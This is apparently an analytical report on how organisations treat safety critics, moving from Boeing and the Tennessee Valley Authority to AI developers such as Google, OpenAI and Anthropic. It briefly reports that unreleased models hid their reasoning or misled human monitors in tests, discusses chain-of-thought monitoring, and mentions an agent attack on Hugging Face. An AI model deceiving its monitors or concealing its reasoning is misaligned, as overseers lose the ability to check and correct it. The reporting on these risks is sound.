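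Boeing denied retaliation, and OSHA found in its favour. Barnett appealed to a Labor Department judge but died in March 2024, before he had finished giving evidence, so the appeal ended without a ruling on whether his criticism had caused his treatment. The police concluded that he had killed himself. By his account, the poor appraisal, a mild formal sanction, came with sidelining, and both came before he left Boeing.

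Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had left excessive gaps where sections of the 787's fuselage meet, which could shorten the aircraft's life. He said his bosses told him to shut up, left him out of meetings and moved him to another aircraft, the 777. If his account is accurate, this was sidelining rather than formal sanction. Boeing called his claims about the 787 inaccurate, pointed to its fatigue tests and said it strictly prohibited retaliation. Salehpour's sworn testimony remains an allegation, and it does not show whether other engineers moved to the 777 at about the same time.

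Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing after two crashes of another of its aircraft, the 737 MAX. The panel, which reported to the FAA in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of staff who check designs on the FAA's behalf to protect their independence, but the panel thought that retaliation against them was still possible, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. This shows that managers had an opportunity to punish critics quietly, but the panel did not judge individual complaints, so its report is not evidence that they punished Barnett or Salehpour.

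### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In August 2020 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced a fine of $606,942 against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that runs nuclear plants. NRC staff had concluded that TVA acted against two employees for raising concerns about a "chilled work environment", where people are less likely to report safety problems because they fear reprisal. The staff withdrew the fine fifteen months after it was announced.

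The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2021) sets out facts that the parties mostly did not dispute. In March 2018 Erin Henderson, a licensing director at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), complained that several people were trying to intimidate and undermine her. They included Beth Wetzel, who worked under her, and Michael McBrearty, who worked at one of TVA's plants. A TVA lawyer investigated and found the complaint against McBrearty justified. TVA put him on paid leave for 83 days, until he resigned to take another job.

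Wetzel was by then on an 18-month loan to an industry body in Washington. She told Henderson's superior, Joseph Shea, by e-mail that Henderson used company processes as "punitive and retaliatory tools". The lawyer found some of her criticisms unsubstantiated and others too vague to pursue, and he called her repetition of them "disrespectful conduct". TVA put her on paid leave in October 2018 and offered a no-fault separation agreement, which she signed and then rescinded. It dismissed her on 14 January 2019. Wetzel and Henderson had each accused the other of retaliation, so a manager who wanted to protect people from reprisals could have sided with either of them.

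Several official bodies then reached different conclusions:

| When | Who | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2020 | Labor Department | Ordered TVA to reinstate Wetzel and pay her more than $200,000 |
| August 2020 | NRC staff | Banned Shea from nuclear work for five years, cited Henderson for a violation and proposed the fine |
| January 2021 | The NRC's commissioners | Agreed with a licensing board that Shea's ban should not apply before a hearing; the staff then dropped both managers' cases |
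| 3 November 2021 | Another licensing board | Rejected every claim against TVA except the one about Wetzel's dismissal |
| 8 November 2021 | NRC staff | Withdrew all the violations and the fine |

McBrearty settled his own complaint with TVA in 2019, according to e-mails published by the NRC (2019).

In its November ruling, the board held that the nuclear whistleblower statute forbids only retaliation that changes a worker's pay or the terms, conditions or privileges of her job, and that paid leave on its own does not do so. It therefore did not have to decide why TVA put McBrearty on leave. On Wetzel's dismissal, it said that the NRC staff had produced "scant evidence" but that enough facts were in dispute to require a hearing. The staff withdrew five days later, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Order* (2021) closed the case. The NRC's original findings no longer stand, but no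 hearing cleared TVA of a retaliatory motive.

The procedural test favours TVA. Before TVA dismissed Wetzel, a review board of employees independent of the decision concluded that no protected report had contributed to the proposed dismissal. The NRC staff argued that this review and the lawyers' investigation were "cover", but the licensing board's majority in Shea's case found no evidence that he had used them to hide deliberate misconduct.

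Henderson's complaint of March 2018, written before the dispute, supports the opposite conclusion. It suggested that Wetzel might have prompted an NRC inspection of Henderson's department. Shea had read the complaint, and the review board relied on his evaluation, so the staff could make a cat's paw argument. But the complaint shows only what Henderson had in mind in March, not why Shea dismissed Wetzel ten months later, and Shea denied that its allegations were his grounds.

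The date of a dismissal can also be misleading, because the employer may have planned it earlier. On 19 September 2018, TVA's review board considered the plan to dismiss Wetzel, so her complaint to OSHA could have prompted the plan only if she had made it before then. She had already complained by the time she was dismissed, and OSHA (2019) added the dismissal to her complaint in a letter written the next day. Those later events alone make the dismissal look like a reprisal for going to OSHA.

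The Labor Department sided with Wetzel partly because it interpreted the same conduct differently. TVA said it fired her for insubordination after she spoke badly of Henderson, but the department found that she had properly raised safety concerns and given honest testimony to an internal investigation (Insurance Journal, 2020). OSHA's test at that stage is also easier to meet, because investigators need only reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred and need not resolve every conflict in the evidence. TVA said it would appeal.

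Wetzel was removed from work three months before being dismissed, and McBrearty was removed before resigning. Paid leave is hard to classify because an employer records it as it would a suspension, but may describe it as a pause while it investigates. In August 2019, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA had ordered TVA to reinstate an unnamed employee who had been put on paid leave and then dismissed. TVA therefore either used this sequence at least once more or was accused of it twice by the same person.

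### Why an employer chooses one or the other

These cases are a poor sample. Investigators looked at Thiokol because seven people had died, and at TVA because workers filed complaints. An engineer whose manager sidelined her before a successful launch would probably not appear in any public record. Workers are also more likely to bring a case over a dismissal than over being left out of a meeting, so sidelining probably leads to dismissal less often than lawsuits suggest. With so few cases, any pattern in employers' choices is tentative.

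Thiokol had good reasons not to fire Boisjoly. He had testified in public, and he knew the joints so well that the company kept asking him for technical details. Sidelining him let the company use his knowledge without letting him speak to the customer. He suspected that it also wanted to be able to say, "Yes, Roger Boisjoly still works here". Wetzel was less famous, and TVA had already lent her to another organisation for 18 months, so it could evidently manage without her. Both cases fit the idea that employers sideline critics who are visible and hard to replace, and dismiss others. Bowen's case at Citigroup partly fits. The bank put him on leave after he had written to its most senior people, but it no longer seemed to need his expertise.

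Outside attention can also make sidelining a critic harmful to the company. Thiokol reversed McDonald's transfer within weeks of the senators' protest, much sooner than a lawsuit would have. But attention works best on things a company can change by announcement, such as a title or a reporting line. It did much less for Boisjoly's relations with his colleagues, and Locke's remark about the commission suggests that he expected the attention to fade.

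A regulator's presence may affect the form of the treatment more than its severity. TVA's review board, which existed specifically to stop retaliation, approved Wetzel's dismissal. The procedure worked as intended if the dismissal was justified, but otherwise it gave TVA a file of legal advice and approvals to show the NRC. A manager who simply stopped inviting her to meetings would have had no such file. Employers under close supervision may therefore prefer documented action to quiet exclusion. Thiokol had less reason to build a file, because NASA, which oversaw its work on the boosters, was also the customer its engineers had embarrassed.

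## Sidelining at AI developers

The public evidence about AI developers is thinner than that about Thiokol or the Tennessee Valley Authority. Most of it comes from resignation statements, leaks to reporters and short replies from company spokespeople, plus some sworn testimony from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Outsiders can rarely compare how a critic was treated with how colleagues who kept quiet were treated.

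### Whittaker and Stapleton at Google

In November 2018, some 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, later said that Google had retaliated by cutting back their jobs. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, was not a safety critic. Whittaker was closer to being one, because she had also organised protests against Project Maven, in which Google used AI to help the Pentagon identify objects in drone footage.

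*Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) describes an internal letter by Google employees. In it, Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout, the company told her it would demote her, take away half of her reports and drop a project it had already approved. She wrote that after she complained to human resources and her vice-president, her manager began to ignore her, other people got her work, and the company told her to go on medical leave although she was not ill. By her account, Google investigated and reversed the demotion only after her lawyer contacted it. Google replied that it regularly reorganises teams and reassigns people as the business changes, and that "There has been no retaliation here."

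According to Wired, Stapleton said that executives had also e-mailed her colleagues to say there was "never a demotion". Both sides could be right if she kept her grade and pay but lost half of her staff. Google would then have sidelined her without formally sanctioning her. Google later said that a thorough investigation had found no evidence of retaliation, and that managers had given her team a "Culture Award" for her part in the walkout. The reversal suggests that Google had no pressing business need for the change, but employers also back down from decisions they could defend, because a lawsuit would cost more.

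Whittaker says her manager told her in late December 2018 that she would probably have to leave Google's Cloud division. In March 2019 he told her that Cloud wanted more revenue, and that her work on AI ethics and her role at the AI Now Institute, an outside research group she had co-founded, no longer fit. She says Jeff Dean, an executive working on AI, approved her move to a research group on 1 April. Employees then petitioned against Google's new advisory council on AI because one member was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google disbanded the council, and Whittaker says her transfer was cancelled two weeks after the petition went out.

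The December warning came only a few weeks after the walkout, but months before the council protest, so it cannot have been a response to the protest. Whittaker thought the revenue explanation strange because Cloud had its own AI ethics team. That arguably supports Google's explanation, since a division with such a team has less need of another researcher who also runs an outside institute. The transfer's cancellation is harder to explain, because Cloud's need for revenue was a reason for Cloud to let her go, but not for a different group to turn her away after an executive had accepted her. It is the best evidence of retaliation in the case, although all the dates come from Whittaker.

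Stapleton left Google in June 2019 and Whittaker in July, according to GoogleWalkout's *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*. By then, Stapleton had her old job back "at least on paper", according to a statement quoted in The Verge.

### Superalignment's computing power

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Such teams need computing power for most of their work because they test ideas by training and running models. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Transformer reported. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that the team never received the promised computing power.

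The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", which fixed the amount at the date of the promise. Transformer describes it instead as 20% of the company's total computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 a year later, the 20 units due to the team would have fallen to 5% of the total. Leike's researchers could therefore have felt very short of computing power even if OpenAI was keeping its word. Fortune's report suggests, however, that the shortfall was real and not just a dispute over wording.

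Even if Superalignment did receive less computing power than it was promised, there are several possible causes. Every research team at a fast-growing AI developer probably wants more computing power than it gets. If OpenAI's other teams also received about half of what managers had promised them, Superalignment was affected by an ordinary shortage, but if they received the full amount, someone had decided to give safety research lower priority. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how much each team was promised and how much it received.

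Leike's own statement gives some support to the lost-argument account. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" before he "reached a breaking point". So, unlike Rocha's team at NASA, he had put his case to the people in charge. They were entitled to disagree with him and spend less on his work. But they had made a promise, and if they changed their minds, they owed it to the team to say that the promise no longer held and explain why.

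There is little evidence that anyone cut the team's computing power to punish Leike. The closest evidence of a personal motive dates from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. Transformer noted that Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded employees who later left appeared not to have signed, although Leike did call on the board to resign. If Altman held this against them, any reprisal would have been for their stance in a leadership fight. Outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from a reprisal for safety criticism, because the same people were involved in both.

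OpenAI closed the team the same week Leike and Sutskever left, saying it was integrating the team's work across its research. The closure therefore did not cause their departures, though the shortage may have led Leike to leave.

### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo gave up equity when he left OpenAI so that he could criticise it. In August 2024 he told Goldman that the company was marginalising people focused on safety, and that about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained. He said the departures were not coordinated, and he thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company moved towards products.

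Losing about 14 of 30 people in a few months is heavy, though how heavy depends on turnover elsewhere in the company. If OpenAI had lost 20% of its other researchers over the same period (an invented figure), ordinary turnover would account for about six of the 14. Kokotajlo had left four months before he gave the count, so he presumably relied on friends who were still there, and he said he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. In the reply Goldman printed, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers. It said it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate" about AI risk was crucial.

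A team can lose half its members to resignations without the rest losing any access, so the departures alone do not show sidelining. More specifically, he described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A researcher who cannot publish has lost much of her influence, even if she keeps her job and her computing power. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for resigning two months later. The two complaints are fairly good evidence that the limits existed, but they do not show that OpenAI applied them only to critics. A company about to launch products might vet everybody's papers.

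### Teams that OpenAI closed or reorganised

OpenAI changed the leadership or structure of its safety work at least five more times in the two years after it closed Superalignment.

| When | What changed | What happened to the people | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry stopped leading Preparedness | He moved to work on AI reasoning | It made no public announcement |
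| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed | Brundage, its leader, had resigned; the others could look for other jobs in the company | Other departments would absorb the team |
| Spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading Preparedness | He became an "intern" on a health-care team | It had put safety governance under one committee, and he was excited about other areas |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment closed | Its seven staff joined other teams; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" | The change was routine |
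| July 2026 | The safety teams moved under a research executive | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left | Faster training and shorter release cycles put more demands on safety |

The changes at Preparedness worried people inside the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person with a safety role "who was empowered at all". The Information reported that he moved days before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety. But there is no sign that Mądry or Candela had objected to anything, so neither is clearly a sidelined critic. Candela announced his move cheerfully, saying he was writing code again after eleven years. The simplest explanation is that he wanted the job, although people who have been pushed aside sometimes sound cheerful too.

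Brundage criticised OpenAI and its peers when he left, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the same subject, testified in 2026 about the closure of the AGI Readiness team. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that the team would close and offered its members the chance to find other work at the company. She saw nothing that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. She had also worried that the new board members had less safety experience than those they replaced.

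The Mendocino Voice reports that she learned at the same time that Superalignment would close, which conflicts with the announcement OpenAI had made in May. Courthouse News reports only that she left after OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, which fits the other records better. During cross-examination, a lawyer asked her whether she understood how much computing power AI development needs and that deals with Microsoft supplied some of it. The lawyer was presumably suggesting that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without commercial partners. That may explain why the company put products first, but not why it closed a small policy team that needed little computing power.

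Mission Alignment is the hardest of these cases to classify, because sources disagree about what the team did. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* broke the story; its writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) used OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Ftrain quotes a version of the same article in which the team's purpose was to communicate the company's mission to the public and to employees. Data Phoenix reports that the team did both and also checked whether OpenAI's internal operations matched the mission. Gizmodo treated the team as Superalignment's successor, which seems doubtful given that it had six or seven people who spent at least part of their time on communication.

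OpenAI said that members of the disbanded Mission Alignment team would do similar work in other groups, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, but did not specify which. Achiam went from leading the team to being chief futurist with, as far as outsiders could tell, no staff, which looks like sidelining. Yet he testified at the Musk trial that the new role was "my best attempt to have us fulfill the mission of OpenAI", in a passage copied in TechYes' *Achiam started at OpenAI as an intern in the summer of 2017*. He had reasons to be tactful when testifying at his employer's trial, but he had no need to sound so enthusiastic. He left in July 2026, and AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026) reports that he told staff no single incident had caused his departure. He planned to continue working on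 safe AI outside the large developers.

Heidecke left the same month, after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The merger put OpenAI's safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years, according to The Next Web. The new head, Mia Glaese, already ran alignment research, as Wired reported, so the safety staff had a leader with an interest in their work. Whether Heidecke objected to the merger is unknown.

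Unlike the earlier changes, those of that summer can be compared with the departures of executives who had no known objection about safety, and the comparison favours the by-product account. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI lost its chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had been on leave for health reasons, within about a month as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Heidecke and Achiam also left, as did the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. One anonymous source called the departures a long-overdue clearing of "underperforming leadership". Axios does not say whom the source had in mind, and the description could be fair to a weak sales chief but unfair to a stubborn safety chief.

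### Google moves its responsibility team

In 2026 Google began moving its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats.

Critics of OpenAI had complained that summer when it moved safety staff into research, and others complained when Google moved such staff out. Both complaints can be reasonable, because safety staff lose some independence inside a laboratory and some access outside it. A global affairs department adds another difficulty if it mainly deals with governments and the public, because a frank warning about a model can embarrass the people who have to defend it.

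The move involved 90 people, most of whom had presumably never objected to a launch, so it is very weak evidence of how any one critic was treated. An organisation chart also does not show whether the team has lost influence, which depends on facts such as whether its members can still test a model before DeepMind has settled on a release date.

### Resignations from Anthropic

Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in February 2026, in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves". FutureParty's *AI Leaders Raise AI Alarm Bells* identifies him as Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher. His resignation letter described pressures inside the company but no reprisal, and nothing public suggests that Anthropic had taken away his duties or staff. News reports often list him beside Leike and Brundage, but on this evidence he was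 a critic who left without having been sidelined.

Pressure can still weaken a critic who keeps his access. A researcher who feels that every week of testing loses the company customers may ask for fewer weeks, much as Thomson's colleagues at the State Department gave way on one issue to stay useful on the next. He could not point to lost meetings or staff, and might not be able to name anyone who had treated him badly.

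Anthropic responded differently to criticism when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften their language for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios still described Hubinger as the company's alignment lead in late November, so he evidently did not lose that role for speaking.

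This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it appears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that same month arguing that the industry must pace its development of frontier models, and the alignment lead quoted it approvingly. An employee risks little by agreeing with a critic when the chief executive mostly agrees too. A stronger test would be how Anthropic treats an employee who tells it to cancel a particular model that Amodei wants to train.

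### Disagreement over unreleased models

By the autumn of 2026, the argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI had moved from team structures to whether to release their newest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with these debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. In tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a misleading account of it.

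The employees disagreed with each other as well as with their managers. Some thought the problem could be fixed, some wanted the companies to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted them to stop training new ones. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

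OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that neither company's executives responded specifically to the charge about profits.

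Some of the companies' actions support their replies. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that it had temporarily halted some training and delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra until it met internal safety standards. This suggests that the company did not ignore every warning, but it does not show that managers listened to internal critics in particular. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company that July, and the danger was by then hard to miss. Inc. Russia adds that outsiders cannot check the employees' claims while the models remain secret.

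The Axios report is limited evidence about sidelining. The employees complained about executives' judgement, not about losing their own access or staff, and people who know the details of an unreleased model have evidently kept some access. It is also impossible to tell from two dozen sources across two large companies how many employees "many" means. The sources may have spoken anonymously because they feared reprisal, but they were also discussing confidential models, and giving their names could have broken company rules.

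### Losing a team and losing a place

Whittaker and Stapleton described decisions about themselves, whereas Leike complained about a budget shared by his whole team. The difference matters because critics are not spread evenly through a company. For example, a developer might have 1,000 employees, of whom 50 have objected to a launch, including 20 in a safety team of 25. If the company closes that team, 40% of the objectors lose their posts, compared with about 0.5% of everybody else. In a survey, objectors would be roughly 76 times as likely to have lost their posts, even if nobody who made the decision knew who had objected.

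The closure could also be a reprisal. A manager who wanted to remove those 20 people might close the team and accept the loss of five others. We cannot distinguish these possibilities by comparing objectors with the whole company, but we could by comparing members of the same team. At Superalignment, some members moved to teams where they could continue similar work. If the quiet members got those places and the outspoken ones were offered unrelated work, somebody probably chose between them because of what they had said. If both groups did equally well, the company had turned against the project or reorganised it, and was not singling out its critics. OpenAI has the names and offer dates needed to make this comparison.

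Leike and Brundage resigned before OpenAI announced that their teams would close, and a company may reasonably close a small team whose leader has gone. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment about five months before Achiam left, so that reorganisation could have contributed to the resignation. The dates do not show who first proposed closing each team, or whether the proposal came before the team leader's first serious objection.

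OpenAI made six changes to its safety teams in 26 months. That is a lot, and with each change staff lose time, contacts and knowledge of whom to persuade. But the frequency is weaker evidence of sidelining than OpenAI's critics tend to assume, because a company growing this fast may reorganise its sales and product teams just as often without reporters counting. If so, safety critics lost influence through the same upheaval as everyone else. They may still have lost more than their colleagues, because a new director has less reason to welcome a team that mostly gives reasons to wait than one with a product to sell.

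## Dismissals and restrictive contracts at AI developers

Leike, Brundage and Achiam resigned from OpenAI. Since 2020, Google and OpenAI have also removed at least eight people who worked, or had worked, on AI ethics or safety. For six of them, the company's stated reason was how they had handled information.

### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, which argued that the models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudice from the text they learn from. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions and said she would agree a date to leave if Google could not meet them. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation and ended her employment immediately,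 citing an email to colleagues in which she had criticised its diversity work. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who by then headed Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that Gebru had submitted it for review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, answered that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered the literature. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru's paper to a stricter standard than other people's, which is what Martin's double standard test is meant to detect.

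That evidence is more about the paper than about Gebru's departure. She had lost a dispute over publication and said she would stay only if Google reversed its decision, and an employer may refuse such a condition without wanting to punish her. The speed of her departure is harder to defend, because she had offered to agree a leaving date and had not asked to leave that day. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff that the episode had led some of them to question their place at the company, but he did not concede that Google had fired her.

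Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021, after she used automated scripts to search her messages for examples of how it had treated Gebru. It dismissed her in February. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal.

Both statements could be true, because an employee who copies records to prove retaliation may give the employer a legitimate ground for dismissal that it did not have before.

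### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to research on reasoning. The company accused both of leaking. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had leaked. Much less is public about Izmailov's case than about Aschenbrenner's.

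Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to protect its models and research secrets from foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he sent it to the board. According to his account in *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, the HR department then gave him an official warning for sending it. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was being dismissed rather than warned again. He says the alleged leak was a document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI has said that the security concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

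If Aschenbrenner remembers that conversation accurately, it is very direct evidence of retaliation. But OpenAI may have objected to how he circulated the memo more than to its argument. Investigators also asked him about his loyalty to the company and what he had done during the leadership fight of November 2023, when he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Any reprisal may therefore have had more to do with Altman's removal than with Aschenbrenner's concerns about Chinese spies.

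OpenAI's explanation also has some support. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that the company had been advertising for an "insider risk investigator" since at least mid-January 2024, so it was worried about leaks in general some months before it fired him.

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. In *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress wrote that she had warned that the mode would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough.

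OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. The company says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The campaign group wrote that OpenAI fired her "after" she gave the warnings, which is accurate about the order of events but leaves the cause open. Two facts that would help a good deal in determining the cause are not public: whether the colleague complained before or after she objected to the product, and what OpenAI did about similar complaints against managers who supported the product.

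### Korbak, Balesni and Wang before the leak inquiry

The best-documented dispute became public on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and program manager Jasmine Wang from its safety staff.

Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. People can read this and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not do. Developers can also build models that do more of their reasoning internally, which may make them more capable but leaves less to read. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

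By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. According to the Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times, he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

OpenAI let METR, an evaluation nonprofit, investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Mia Glaese, who oversaw research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

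Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. That summer she signed a petition calling for this, and she counted 1,385 other signatories.

None of the three seems to have been sidelined first. OpenAI gave Korbak one of its most sensitive safety jobs, and he wrote publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so, as thezvi recalled after the dismissals. Their treatment doesn't fit the pattern suggested by the Thiokol and TVA cases, in which the employer sidelined the visible expert and dismissed the employee it could manage without.

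A suspected leak may explain why an employer dismisses a critic instead of sidelining her. An employer can sideline somebody whose arguments are inconvenient, but it will want to dismiss somebody it thinks is passing on secrets.

### The phone checks and the reasons given

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". The report prompted the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) to publish questions to OpenAI on 9 September about how technical changes to Astra would affect oversight of its agents.

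Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

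Each of the three reports a different reason:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it |

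Korbak says OpenAI told him this only in conversation and gave no details of what he had said or when. Balesni took the reason he was given to mean that OpenAI thought he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang says she opened one sensitive e-mail by mistake, because her phone mixed the executive's inbox with her own, and that she told the executive immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

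OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself. That seems to conflict with the reason Wang says she was given, unless OpenAI objected to something she did with the access. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that the company told NPR all three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

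### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to leave its models open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers keep talking to people outside the company. They also wanted written rules on how staff may work with outside organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their view that they had acted "within the working norms of the time".

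OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express printed in full in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They said the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and that "we have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". They agreed with the letter's recommendations. They did not say what the further breach was, or whether the three researchers had been told about it.

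An employer has good reasons not to publish a detailed accusation, which could reveal the secret it wanted to protect, expose other employees and invite a libel claim. But it could still give the accused a written explanation, since they already know the secrets. The three people accused here say they have never seen the accusation they are trying to answer. That may be only because lawyers often advise employers to write down as little as possible when they might be sued.

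The timing slightly favours OpenAI. The three had been raising concerns for months without any known penalty, and OpenAI dismissed them after a leak inquiry, not after a particular objection. OpenAI was also tightening security generally. In August it moved about a quarter of one division's engineers to security work, according to one source in UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. Contacts that managers had tolerated in June may have looked like violations by September. If so, the researchers could have been following the old norms in good faith while the company sincerely applied new ones.

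That reading is hard to reconcile with the promise to forgive good-faith mistakes. It is also odd that three different alleged offences, one about METR, one about outside organisations in general and one about an inbox, all deserved the same penalty at the same hour. One inquiry can turn up several unrelated offences, and OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. But the obvious thing the three people shared was that they were outspoken about safety, and Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

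The most useful comparison is with the other employees whom investigators questioned, and OpenAI has a list of them. If some who had never criticised the company had also used Signal with disappearing messages or sent drafts to outsiders, their treatment would be strong evidence of whether the dismissal was a response to criticism.

### What followed

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, although frightened employees would be unlikely to give their names to a newspaper. People familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic were still speaking anonymously to Axios in November.

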